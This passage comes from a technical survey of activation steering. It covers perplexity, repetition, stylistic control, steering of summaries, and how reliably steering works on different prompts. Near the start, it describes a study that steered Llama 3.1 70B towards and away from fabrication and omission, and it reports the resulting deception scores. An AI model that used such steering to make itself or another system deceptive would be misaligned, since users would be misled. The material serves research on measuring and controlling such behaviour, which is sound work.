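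Measuring perplexity on text from an outside source is a fairer test. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steered Llama 3.1 70B Instruct towards and away from deception, then measured its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Some vectors came from prompts that told the model to deceive, and others from prompts that only gave it a reason to. Luikham used separate vectors for fabrication (making things up) and omission (leaving things out). Each was a normalised difference of means, computed either at the last token of the prompt or over the tokens of the response. Luikham added the vectors at every token and in 14 layers at once. The table gives the range across vectors of each kind, with positive and negative strengths combined. Without steering, perplexity was 4.81.

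| Size of α | Random vectors | Vectors from the last prompt token | Vectors from response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.86–4.94 | 5.23–5.78 | 5.52–7.99 |
| 1 | 5.12–5.32 | 7.28–9.12 | 9.35–64.51 |
| 1.5 | 5.67–6.09 | 13.44–17.92 | 35.50–11,146 |

The random vectors, which serve as a control, changed perplexity only slightly at strengths where the deception vectors at least tripled it, so the damage depends mainly on the direction of the shift. The damage also grows quickly as strength increases. With most of the vectors from response tokens, the model's predictions went from poor at a strength of 1 to almost useless at 1.5.

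Higher perplexity didn't bring more control over fabrication. At a strength of −1, which should suppress deception, one fabrication vector taken from the last prompt token lowered the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 1.3 out of 100, with a WikiText perplexity of 7.28. A fabrication vector taken from response tokens raised the score to 20.4, with a perplexity of 44.13.

High fixed-text perplexity also didn't always mean unreadable output. At a strength of −1.5, another fabrication vector raised WikiText perplexity to 276, yet a model judge, GPT-4.1 Mini, gave the steered answers an average of 93 out of 100 for coherence. Even the vector with a perplexity of 11,146 produced answers that averaged 76 on one set of prompts and 60 on another. The judge scored bad text too generously. Among answers it scored below 90, its average was about 50, while a human rater's was 24. But leniency probably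 doesn't explain a score of 93. A likelier reason is that Luikham used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the output stays readable as long as that token is sensible. Perplexity depends on the probability of every token in the Wikipedia text, including those to which the steered model gave almost no probability.

### Unsteered models scoring steered text

Output perplexity is closer to what readers of steered text care about, because it is measured on the text that the model wrote. The most informative results come from *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026). Pan, Barron and colleagues steered answers to questions about climate change towards one of four values: scientific accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. The vectors for these values overlapped, so steering towards one also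 moved the activations along the others.

Their correction uses the Gram matrix $G$, whose entries are the dot products between the steering vectors, $G_{ij} = d_i^\top d_j$. If $w$ lists the desired amount of each value, ordinary steering uses $w$ as the coefficients of the vectors, while the corrected version uses $G^{-1}w$. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 0.8, and the user wants only the first value. Adding the first vector alone moves the activation by 1 along the first direction and by 0.8 along the second. The corrected coefficients are 2.78 and −2.22, which move it by 1 and 0. But the combined vector is 1.67 times as long as the first vector alone, so it might damage the text more.

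Pan and colleagues checked this on 50 questions with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct at α = 26. They removed the steering vector and had the same model score the answers without the questions. GPT-4o separately rated fluency from 1 to 5, with instructions to ignore the content.

| Condition | Mean perplexity | Mean fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.27 | 4.16 |
| Ordinary steering | 2.48 | 3.98 |
| Corrected steering | 2.60 | 4.00 |

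The paper calls these scores "self-scored" because the same weights wrote and scored the text. But the vector was removed for scoring, so this report classes them as output perplexity. Their absolute values are probably low largely because decoding was greedy and the scorer was the model that produced the baseline text.

The correction raised perplexity by another 0.12 on average without reducing judged fluency. It also made the steering more specific. In the full experiment, the researchers measured how often a model judge rated an answer as emphasising the target value more than the unsteered answer did, then subtracted the average rate for the other three values. The correction increased this difference from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points, mostly because the other values gained less emphasis.

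A further comparison on 100 questions suggests that higher perplexity partly reflects a change of subject or emphasis. Median perplexity was 2.19 without steering, 2.32 when a prompt asked the model to emphasise the value, and 2.48 with corrected steering. Combining the prompt with corrected steering at full strength gave the highest perplexity, 2.79. However, GPT-4o rated the combination's fluency at 4.01, slightly above the 3.97 for corrected steering alone, and the combination also changed the emphasis far more. The prompting figure should be compared with the steering figures cautiously because the prompted answers came from random sampling and the steered ones from greedy decoding.

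Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, report a similar proportional rise. Their system picks several values relevant to a question, generates a steered comment for each, and has another model combine the comments. Its text had a perplexity of 16.05, compared with 13.98 without steering, which the paper calls "minimal degradation". The paper doesn't name the scoring model, so the 15% rise is hard to interpret, and it's unclear why both figures are so much higher than Pan and colleagues' values.

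#### When steering lowers cross-entropy

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* often reports the opposite relationship between steering and likelihood. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. They measured the likelihood of the first 50 tokens of each response using an unsteered copy of the model with a prompt that asked for the good behaviour.

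They compared three steering methods. The simplest added the same vector to every token's activation. The other two measured each token's activation along the steering direction and changed it only if it was on the wrong side of a threshold. One moved such activations to a chosen target value, while the other reflected them across the threshold, so activations further on the wrong side moved more.

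Cross-entropy was lowest near the strength that gave the best combination of behaviour and coherence, both for the two selective methods and for the fixed vector for compassion. But with the fixed vector for honesty, cross-entropy rose at higher strengths.

Cross-entropy could fall here because steering moved the text towards what the scorer would have written. Pan and colleagues steered a model away from its normal answers and scored the result against its normal behaviour. Here, steering started from a response to a malicious prompt, to which the well-prompted scorer already assigned a low probability. The paper treats the agreement between cross-entropy and the model judge's scores as independent support for its choice of settings. The agreement is some support, but the two measurements overlap because an honest response is more probable under a prompt that asks for honesty. Because of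 the 50-token limit, the measurement also misses any problems that appear later in a response.

#### Using a base model as the scorer

The scorer can also be a base model, which is a language model before it is trained to follow instructions. In *One-Shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-Relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimised steering vectors on single examples. They used the vectors to steer an instruction-tuned model and assessed its output using the corresponding base model's probabilities.

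Scoring steered text with both a chat model and a base model helps when the text has an unusual style. Training a chat model to act as a polite assistant can make it give a low probability to a good casual reply, while a base model may give the same reply an ordinary probability. If only the chat model gives a text a low probability, the steering has probably changed the style without breaking the language. If both models give it a very low probability, damage to the language is a better explanation. Low perplexity under either model doesn't show that a text is good, because both give high probabilities to repetition.

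### Repetition and collapse

Steering can cause repetition by concentrating probability on a few tokens. If the choice in the "I feel" example came up ten times, the unsteered model would have about a 3% chance of writing "okay" all ten times, while the model steered at α = 2 would have about a 59% chance of writing "ecstatic" all ten times.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that under very strong steering, the next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt. The probabilities also stop depending on the earlier words of the response, so greedy decoding would output the same token over and over.

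Repetition can begin at much lower strengths and then sustain itself, because language models are good at copying patterns from earlier in the text and each repetition makes another more likely. An unsteered scoring model has the same ability, which is why a loop can have a very low perplexity. Suppose a scorer gives each token of a sentence a probability of 0.25, so its perplexity is 4. If the sentence then repeats nine more times and the scorer gives each repeated token a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the whole text is 1.20, a much better score than the single sentence gets, even though the repeated text is useless.

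Gibberish raises perplexity. A text of tokens that each have a probability of 0.001 has a perplexity of 1,000. A text that mixes gibberish with a repetitive loop can have a normal perplexity. If 19% of the tokens are gibberish with a probability of 0.001 each and the other 81% belong to a loop with a probability of 0.95 each, perplexity is about 4 again. An average perplexity close to the unsteered value therefore doesn't rule out collapse.

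It helps to report repetition and gibberish separately, as Zheng and colleagues do for three steering methods. The first uses the main axis of variation between contrasting texts, found by principal component analysis, and the second uses the difference of means. The third trains a linear classifier for each value and adds only enough of the vector for the classifier to detect that value.

| Steering method | Repetition | Gibberish |
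|---|---|---|
| Classifier-based | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Principal component | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Difference of means | 15.3% | 11.9% |

The classifier-based method, VISPA's default, produced the least gibberish and the most repetition. Its text had a perplexity of 16.05, which might understate the damage because repetition could have offset some of the increase. The comparison has no repetition rate for unsteered text, so it is unclear how much of the 17.3% repetition rate came from steering.

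Repetition can also build up over a conversation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested this with a steered model and a simulated user, over 5 turns for honesty and 10 for compassion. The researchers measured how often sentences closely resembled one from an earlier turn and how often four-token sequences reappeared. Both measures rise naturally as a conversation gets longer, so the researchers used unsteered conversations for comparison. The fixed vector caused the most repetition. The method that reflected activations across a threshold caused the least, and in the honesty test it stayed close to the unsteered honest model. In the compassion test, coherence also declined over time with the fixed vector but not with the selective methods.

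Responses also grew longer with the fixed compassion vector, from an average of about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. The program cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, so most of these responses probably did not end on their own. Measuring cross-entropy over the first 50 tokens could not have detected this.

### Steering fewer tokens

If adding a vector at every token causes these problems, one remedy is to add it less often. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, decided at random whether to steer each token, with probability $p$:

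$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + m_t\,\alpha v, \qquad m_t \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the program steers token $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Setting $p = 1$ gives ordinary steering. Unsteered tokens can still show the effect of steering, because attention brings in information from steered positions and the words already written influence what follows.

The experiments steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with vectors built from ten SAE features, either to make continuations of toxic prompts less toxic or to make continuations of neutral prompts express fear or sadness. Trained classifiers measured the results. With Llama, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of tokens kept over 75% of the effect.

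The results for Gemma show how much this depends on the task. The classifiers' scores are probabilities, so the reduction means the average probability of toxicity fell by 0.237.

| Tokens actually steered | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering 49% of tokens reduced toxicity 90% as much as steering 87% did, but increased fear only 43% as much. The paper's conclusion that steering every token is largely unnecessary fits the toxicity result much better than the fear result.

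Eshraghi and colleagues measured fluency by GPT-2's perplexity on the text and the share of three- and four-token sequences that recurred. In the toxicity test with Gemma, perplexity and repetition both rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. Repetition evidently didn't lower perplexity enough to hide the other damage. The same pattern appeared when the program steered either all or none of the first 32 or 64 tokens.

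All of these results also relied on three safeguards. After adding the vector, the program restored the activation's original length and limited how far it could extend along the steering direction. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. In a test on part of the Gemma toxicity data, turning on the safeguards reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to roughly a third of its previous level. Some of the drop in repetition must come directly from the penalty, so the drop doesn't show that the activations themselves were less distorted.

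The main comparison kept α at the value chosen for steering every token, so it shows that less steering does less damage, but not that skipping tokens is better than steering all of them more weakly. For small α, the damage per token grows with α², so steering half of the tokens should halve the average damage, while steering every token at half the strength should cut it to a quarter. Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best α tended to rise as they steered fewer tokens, which would offset some of this reduction. A fair test would adjust α until both approaches had the same effect on toxicity or fear, and then compare fluency.

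Choosing which tokens to steer based on their activations may work better than choosing them at random. The selective methods for honesty and compassion don't steer a token if its activation is already on the right side of the threshold, and they caused less repetition than the fixed vector. But they also vary the size of the shift from token to token, so the reduction in repetition may not come from steering fewer tokens.

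### Comparing results across studies

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects perplexity.

| Study | Steered model | Text | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | unsteered answers | steered model |
| Luikham | Llama 3.1 70B | Wikipedia | steered model |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | steered answers, without the questions | same model, unsteered |
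| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B | steered comments | not named |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Llama 3.3 70B | first 50 tokens of steered responses | same model, unsteered, with a good prompt |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | steered continuations | GPT-2 |

Comparisons within a study are valid if the conditions use the same scorer, context, decoding method and rule for text length. Pan and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and corrected steering meets this standard, as does Luikham's comparison of deception vectors with random ones.

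Absolute perplexities from different studies are not comparable. GPT-2 and Llama divide text into different tokens, so their per-token values are in different units. The method of averaging also affects the result. If two texts have cross-entropies of 1 and 3 nats, the average of their perplexities is 11.4, but the perplexity calculated from their average cross-entropy is 7.4.

A different scorer can reverse the direction of the change in perplexity, so using the percentage change from each study's baseline doesn't solve the problem. In the "I feel" example, the unsteered model's perplexity rises from 2.23 on unsteered text to 9.45 on text generated at α = 2. Another scorer, trained on cheerful writing, might give "okay", "happy" and "ecstatic" probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its perplexity on the same two sets of text would fall from 4.21 to 2.07.

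One can still compare the direction of results when studies use the same measurement. Luikham, using WikiText, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues, using web text, both found that steering makes a model worse at predicting general writing, and that stronger steering makes it worse still. Output perplexity can rise or fall, depending on whether steering moves the text away from or towards what the scoring model predicts. It rose when Pan and colleagues steered a model away from its usual answers, and the equivalent cross-entropy often fell when researchers steered a badly prompted model back towards good behaviour. To compare the size of these effects, researchers would have to score all the steered and unsteered texts with one model, in the same context, and count repetition separately.

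## Which features of style steering changes, and how reliably

A change in perplexity shows that steering altered a text, but not which features it altered. Researchers therefore measure specific features, such as verb tense, sentiment or formality, with and without steering. Steering changes most of the features they have tested. But many of the measurements also depend on the topic or quality of the text, and an average change can hide large differences between prompts.

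### Grammar

Grammar is a good starting point because there is usually a right answer to questions such as whether a verb is in the past tense. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards a chosen tense or aspect. Aspect marks whether an event is complete, ongoing or repeated. "She drives", "she is driving" and "she has driven" are all in the present tense but differ in aspect.

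The vectors came from sentences labelled with their tense and aspect. For each category, such as the past tense, the researchers computed

$$v = \frac{\Sigma^{+}\mu}{\lVert \Sigma^{+}\mu \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for sentences in the category and $\Sigma^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of their covariance matrix. This gives less weight to directions in which sentences of the same tense differ widely from each other, since those differences probably have little to do with tense.

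The models had three tasks: write any sentence, repeat a given sentence, or convert a sentence to another tense or aspect. The prompts for the last two included worked examples. To count successes, the researchers fed each output back into the model without steering, and a linear classifier identified the tense and aspect from the activations. They called an output degenerate if it had no verb or repeated too many words or phrases. Efficacy was the share of all outputs that had the target tense or aspect and were not degenerate. Selectivity was the share that also left the other property unchanged, such as the aspect when the target was a tense.

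When the models could write any sentence, efficacy for tense was 94% with Llama and 96% with Qwen. For aspect, it was 66% with Llama and 51% with Qwen. On the tasks with worked examples, the best result was 73%, for tense with Qwen, and the worst was 18%, for aspect with both models. These figures come from the best layer and strength found in a broad search, so a setting chosen in advance would probably do worse. The table shows the best settings for simple addition of the vector.

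| Task | Llama, tense | Llama, aspect | Qwen, tense | Qwen, aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write any sentence | layer 13, α = 5 | layer 19, α = 15 | layer 20, α = 100 | layer 21, α = 150 |
| Repeat a sentence | layer 11, α = 15 | layer 14, α = 15 | layer 22, α = 200 | layer 21, α = 200 |
| Convert a sentence | layer 13, α = 5 | layer 18, α = 20 | layer 22, α = 200 | layer 22, α = 225 |

Qwen needs a much larger α mainly because its activations are larger, so a shift of the same length changes them proportionally less. Activations also grow from layer to layer, and the best α tends to grow with them. The best α also depends on the task, because the prompt can counteract the vector. If the model has to repeat "I jumped into the lake", the prompt makes the past tense more likely, which works against a vector for the future tense. This probably explains why most of the tasks with worked examples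 needed stronger steering, although converting tense with Llama did not.

Efficacy doesn't measure whether the text keeps its meaning. Asked for a random sentence, Llama wrote one in the present tense about the sun shining brightly in the sky. When the researchers steered it towards the same tense, it wrote about a 25-year-old student in the United States instead. In the repetition task, steering towards the past turned "He has thought about this" into "He had not thought about anything else", which has the right tense but a different meaning.

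Klerings and colleagues measured this topic shift with BERTScore, which uses a language model's activations to compare the meaning of two texts. Among successful outputs, the average similarity between steered and unsteered text was 0.56 for free sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for conversion. Steering worked best on free sentences, where the content also changed most. That task had no source sentence to stay close to, so the model had more freedom to change both the steered feature and the content.

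In a small set of examples that the researchers checked by hand, the effect also depended on when the past-tense vector was added. Adding it once, just before the verb, turned "It is snowing" into "It was snowing". Adding it at the verb itself was too late to have any effect, and adding it at every generated token produced "It was a day".

### Sentiment and emotion

Researchers had already steered broader kinds of style using labelled collections of text. In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) computed each style's vector from a whole dataset by subtracting the mean for texts in all the other styles from the mean for texts in that style. To steer towards anger, one therefore doesn't need to know whether the model would otherwise have sounded sad or neutral.

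The vectors for sentiment came from restaurant reviews, those for six emotions from Reddit comments, and those for writing style from Shakespeare and modern translations. The researchers also tried vectors optimised to reproduce individual sentences, as Subramani and colleagues did. Optimising the vectors for the restaurant reviews took 150 hours, whereas recording activations took at most 8 hours per dataset and produced vectors that steered more strongly.

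"Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models" tested steering on Alpaca 7B, an early chat model, with 49 subjective prompts, such as a request to describe a piece of artwork, and 50 factual ones, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" VADER, a tool that relies on a list of positive and negative words, scored sentiment, and a trained classifier scored emotion. Both scores moved in the intended direction on the subjective prompts but barely changed on the factual ones, since a short factual answer leaves little room for tone.

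These scores can't distinguish a change of tone from a change of topic. Konen and colleagues steered a model with a vector for positive restaurant reviews and asked it what a family's typical day was like in 1980. The answer described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. Its tone was positive, but the emphasis on food came from the restaurant reviews. Broken text can also score highly. One vector for sadness made the model repeat the word "sadly" while describing a fictional woman, and an emotion classifier would probably rate that text as very sad.

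Konen and colleagues had no numerical measure for the Shakespearean style, which is the closest of their three styles to what people usually mean by writing style. The steered example has phrases like "the bondage of sorrow", so the vector clearly affects the wording, but one example can't show how often it works. They left human ratings to later work.

### One writer's manner

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, tried to capture one person's writing style. Their method, StyleVector, starts with text the person has already written, such as headlines for a set of articles. GPT-3.5 then writes a headline for each article without any information about the person. The steering vector is the difference between the mean last-token activations for the person's headlines and for GPT-3.5's. Both headlines in each pair are about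 the same article, so much of the content should cancel out.

The researchers steered Llama 2 7B with each user's vector and measured how much the output's wording overlapped with what the user had written, using ROUGE-L and METEOR. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. METEOR also counts matches between related word forms. The table shows the ROUGE-L scores.

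| Task | Unsteered | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Posts on a topic | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Titles of academic papers | 0.109 | 0.137 |
| Paraphrased tweets | 0.251 | 0.283 |

StyleVector's gains were large for academic titles and tweets but close to zero for abstracts and news headlines. METEOR scores rose on all six tasks. StyleVector also did better on average than fine-tuning a separate set of weights for each user, and needed about 1/1,700 of the storage.

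Word overlap is a poor measure of style. One user often wrote headlines with a phrase, a colon and then some advice, such as "Social Media Gone Awry: Tips for Teens to Stay Safe". If a model wrote "The Internet at Home: Advice Every Parent Needs", it would match that pattern but score 0 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, because it shares no words with the user's headline. "Tips for Teens to Stay Safe Online" would score 0.71 without following the pattern.

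This user's example also suggests that some of the gain had little to do with personal style. Without steering, Llama wrote "Set boundaries and rules for internet use", which reads more like advice than a headline. With steering, it wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". The colon and the word "tips" match the user's habits, but steering also made the output look like a headline.

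Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues had GPT rewrite the user's old headlines and then recomputed the vector from the rewrites. When GPT removed the colons, the steered headline had no colon, and when it added exclamation marks, the steered headline ended with one. This shows that the vector can transfer specific punctuation habits, although the test covered only one user and one article.

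The contrast also has a problem, because a person wrote one side of every pair and GPT-3.5 wrote the other. The vector therefore includes any general difference between human writing and GPT-3.5's. Classifiers trained on the activations could tell users' texts from GPT-3.5's with an average AUROC above 0.85 at every layer. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model encodes each user's style, but a classifier could do as well by detecting machine text. Steering with a different user's vector would help separate these explanations. If it raised the scores just as much, the vector would mostly represent what human writers have in common.

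### Formality and complexity

StyleVector needs two texts with the same content for every difference it computes. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, avoid this by running one text through two versions of a model. They first fine-tune the model on, say, formal texts, using LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. For each text $d_i$ they compute

$$\Delta_i = f(M_{\text{formal}}, d_i) - f(M_{\text{base}}, d_i)$$

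where $f$ is the average output of a feed-forward step over the tokens of the response. Since the text is the same in both terms, the difference comes from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could still teach the model the usual topics of formal texts as well as their style. To reduce this, the training objective pulls the activations of formal texts together and pushes them away from those of informal texts. The method then keeps the eight main axes of variation among the differences and takes their geometric median, which outliers affect less than the mean.

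GPT-4.1 rated the steered answers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as fluency, scientific accuracy and the difficulty of the knowledge involved. The table compares the difficulty ratings for Qwen 2.5 7B with those for contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues' difference-of-means method.

| Method | Steered towards complex | Steered towards simple | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition, last token | 5.37 | 4.18 | 1.19 |
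| Contrastive activation addition, average over tokens | 8.00 | 2.85 | 5.15 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 2.77 | 5.65 |

Most of the improvement over the standard method came from averaging the activations over all tokens. When Wang and colleagues computed their own vector from the last token only, control disappeared, and the "complex" answers scored 4.26 for difficulty while the "simple" ones scored 4.73. This makes sense because style is spread over a whole text and the last token carries only part of it. Removing any of the other components changed the gap between the two scores less.

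The ratings for difficulty and formality rose roughly in proportion to α over a wide range, so the control is continuous, as the paper intended. But steering towards complexity also made the text more formal, and steering towards formality made it more complex. Wang and colleagues describe this as a natural association between advanced content and formal language, which may well be true, but the vectors still don't isolate one feature from the other. Pan and colleagues' steering towards values had a similar problem.

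Steering also changed the content. Qwen's rating for scientific accuracy was 8.59 when steered towards complexity and 6.85 when steered towards simplicity. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratings were 7.44 and 4.06. A judge might mark down a simple answer for leaving out detail, but one of the paper's examples contains a factual error. Asked whether magnetic or electric fields influence time and space, the model said in its simplest answer that the fields "do not directly change spacetime". In its more technical answers, it said they contribute to spacetime's curvature, as general relativity implies. The answers therefore differ in their factual claims, although the paper presents them as a smooth progression in style.

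The researchers also used readability formulas, which are easy to reproduce but measure only surface features of a text. The Flesch grade level depends on the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word. Each extra word per sentence adds 0.39 of a school grade, so replacing every second full stop with a semicolon in a text of 15-word sentences would raise its level by almost six grades without making the ideas any harder. Steering towards complexity gave Qwen's answers an average level of 22.78, well beyond the end of secondary school. This shows that the sentences or words got longer, but the GPT-4.1 ratings are better evidence that the ideas got harder.

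### Steering summaries

Summaries are a stricter test because the source text limits what the model can truthfully write. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and normally tested each setting on 250 source texts.

The experiments steered topical focus, sentiment, readability and toxicity. Each steering vector was a difference of means. The vectors for sentiment, readability and toxicity each came from 100 pairs of texts that a language model had written to differ mainly in the target property. Each topic vector came from 49 pairs that contrasted a description of the target topic with descriptions of other topics.

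The researchers measured toxicity and readability with trained classifiers, sentiment with a classifier and VADER, and topical focus by how many of a topic's typical words appeared. To assess quality, they measured fluency with perplexity and variety with the share of distinct two-word sequences, and they used ROUGE and BERTScore to compare the text with a summary written by a person.

#### The effect of strength

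Sentiment rose steadily as α increased from −5 to 5. Topical focus rose up to α = 2 but fell at α = 5, when the text had broken down. Toxicity hardly changed until α reached about 2, probably because safety training had made the models avoid toxic language. By then the summaries often consisted of toxic words in a loop, so the higher toxicity scores don't mean the models wrote coherent toxic summaries.

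As steering strength increased, the summaries got worse in two stages. They first included invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that weren't in the article. At higher strengths, they began to repeat words associated with the target. Steering for sentiment led to invented facts more often than steering for readability, since making a sad story cheerful usually requires different events, while simplifying it mostly requires different words. At the same strength, larger models' summaries degraded less.

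Even so, changes in readability sometimes distorted the meaning. One article reported a warning that the United States would cause a global economic disaster unless politicians raised its debt limit. When the researchers combined steering towards complexity with a prompt that asked for complex language, the summary turned this conditional warning into a statement of fact, beginning "The United States is precipitating a global economic calamity".

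Braun and colleagues checked their automatic measures by having GPT-5 mini rate summaries from 0 to 1. Positive values of α steer towards simpler language.

| α | Faithful to the source | Fluent | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

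According to the paper, serious damage occurs at strengths above α = 2, but the judge's fluency ratings had already fallen by more than half at 2. Simplicity reached its maximum of 0.94 at α = 0.5, where fluency was intact, so there was little reason to go as high as 2. One of the automatic readability scores kept improving up to α = 2, so relying on that score alone would have meant choosing one of the worst settings in the table.

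Steering one property mostly didn't affect the others until the text broke down. The exception was steering toward toxicity, which also made the sentiment more negative. Steering toward negative sentiment didn't make the text more toxic, since a summary can be gloomy without being abusive.

#### Prompting, steering and both together

To compare steering with prompting, the researchers added an instruction to the summary request, such as to use simple and easy-to-understand language. The table shows the results on news articles for the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters. "Less" and "more" refer to prompts that discouraged or encouraged the property. For reading grade, "more" means more readable, so the grade should fall.

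| Property | α = −2 | α = −1 | Prompt: less | Neutral prompt | Prompt: more | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical focus | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading grade | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

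At a steering strength of α = 1, steering and prompting had similar effects on most properties of the summaries. At α = 2, steering had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment but lowered quality, while prompting had almost no effect on quality. Prompting was also better at making the language more complex. Raising α from 1 to 2 didn't make the summaries simpler, and their reading grades varied much more.

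Larger models followed instructions better, so prompting became about as strong as steering. This is closer to the benchmark results of Wu and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues, which favoured prompting.

Steering and prompting work well together. With Gemma 3 12B, moving sentiment by roughly 0.5 in either direction took an α of about ±1.5 with steering alone, but only ±0.5 with a matching prompt. At moderate strengths, the combination also produced toxic summaries, which neither method did alone. Adding a prompt can make the damage to the text worse at the same α, so the benefit comes from being able to steer less.

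Braun and colleagues also tried leaving a token unsteered if its activation was already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the effect. They kept α the same, as Eshraghi and colleagues did in their main comparison, so a smaller α might have worked just as well.

### Differences between prompts

All of these results are averages, and the same vector can affect one prompt strongly, leave another unchanged and push a third in the wrong direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis by Joschka Braun, describes how Tan and colleagues showed this in 2024 by steering Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B on multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For many behaviours, a substantial share of the questions were "anti-steerable": the vector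 made the target answer less likely relative to the alternative.

The measurement compares the logits of the two possible answers. If $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ is the other one, then

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-), \qquad \Delta m = m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{unsteered}}$$

and a question is anti-steerable if $\Delta m$ is negative. Part of the problem was that the models favoured certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the training data were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, so the difficulty depends largely on the behaviour or on the questions used to represent it. Adding instructions to the prompt usually made steering weaker.

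The effect of steering would vary somewhat even if the vector shifted the logits equally on every prompt. Raising one token's logit by 1 increases its probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but only from 0.001 to 0.0027. This difference may explain why steering had so little effect on Konen and colleagues' factual prompts. It can't explain anti-steerable questions, because $\Delta m$ already measures the shift in logits. On those questions, the layers after the intervention must have turned the same added vector into different logit shifts in different contexts.

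An average can hide all of this. Suppose we test two vectors for casual speech on ten prompts. For each prompt, $m$ compares the logits of a casual opening word and a formal one, and the model picks the word with the higher logit.

| | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift $\Delta m$ | +1 on all ten prompts | +4 on four, 0 on three, −2 on three |
| Average shift | +1 | +1 |
| Prompts that moved the wrong way | 0 | 3 |
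| Openings that become casual if $m$ was −0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Openings that become casual if $m$ was −2 | 0 | 4 |

Both vectors have the same average shift. If the model only slightly prefers the formal word, vector A changes every opening and vector B changes four. If the preference is stronger, vector A changes none of them, even though it moves every logit in the right direction. These cases would look identical in a report that gave only the average shift.

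Averaging can also hide differences in scores for whole texts. If a vector raised sentiment by 0.6 on each of Konen and colleagues' 49 subjective prompts and did nothing on the 50 factual ones, the average rise would be 0.30, although no single answer changed by that amount. Similarly, if steering leaves an output unchanged, any detector that scores only the text must give it the same score. A small average change in detector scores could therefore mean that steering barely affects the detector even when it changes the text, or that it barely changed most of the texts.

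Reporting the spread of scores helps show how reliably steering works, but it doesn't show whether each text changed by a similar amount. In the summarisation study, steering the 1-billion-parameter Llama with α = 1 raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.20, while the spread between summaries stayed about the same. That could happen if every summary became slightly more positive, or if some became much more positive and others more negative. Comparing the steered and unsteered summaries of each article would show which happened.

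### What predicts reliability

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun looked for signs in the training data that a vector would be unreliable. The experiments used Llama 2 7B and 36 of the behaviours that Tan and colleagues had studied. For each behaviour, Braun computed a difference of means from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions.

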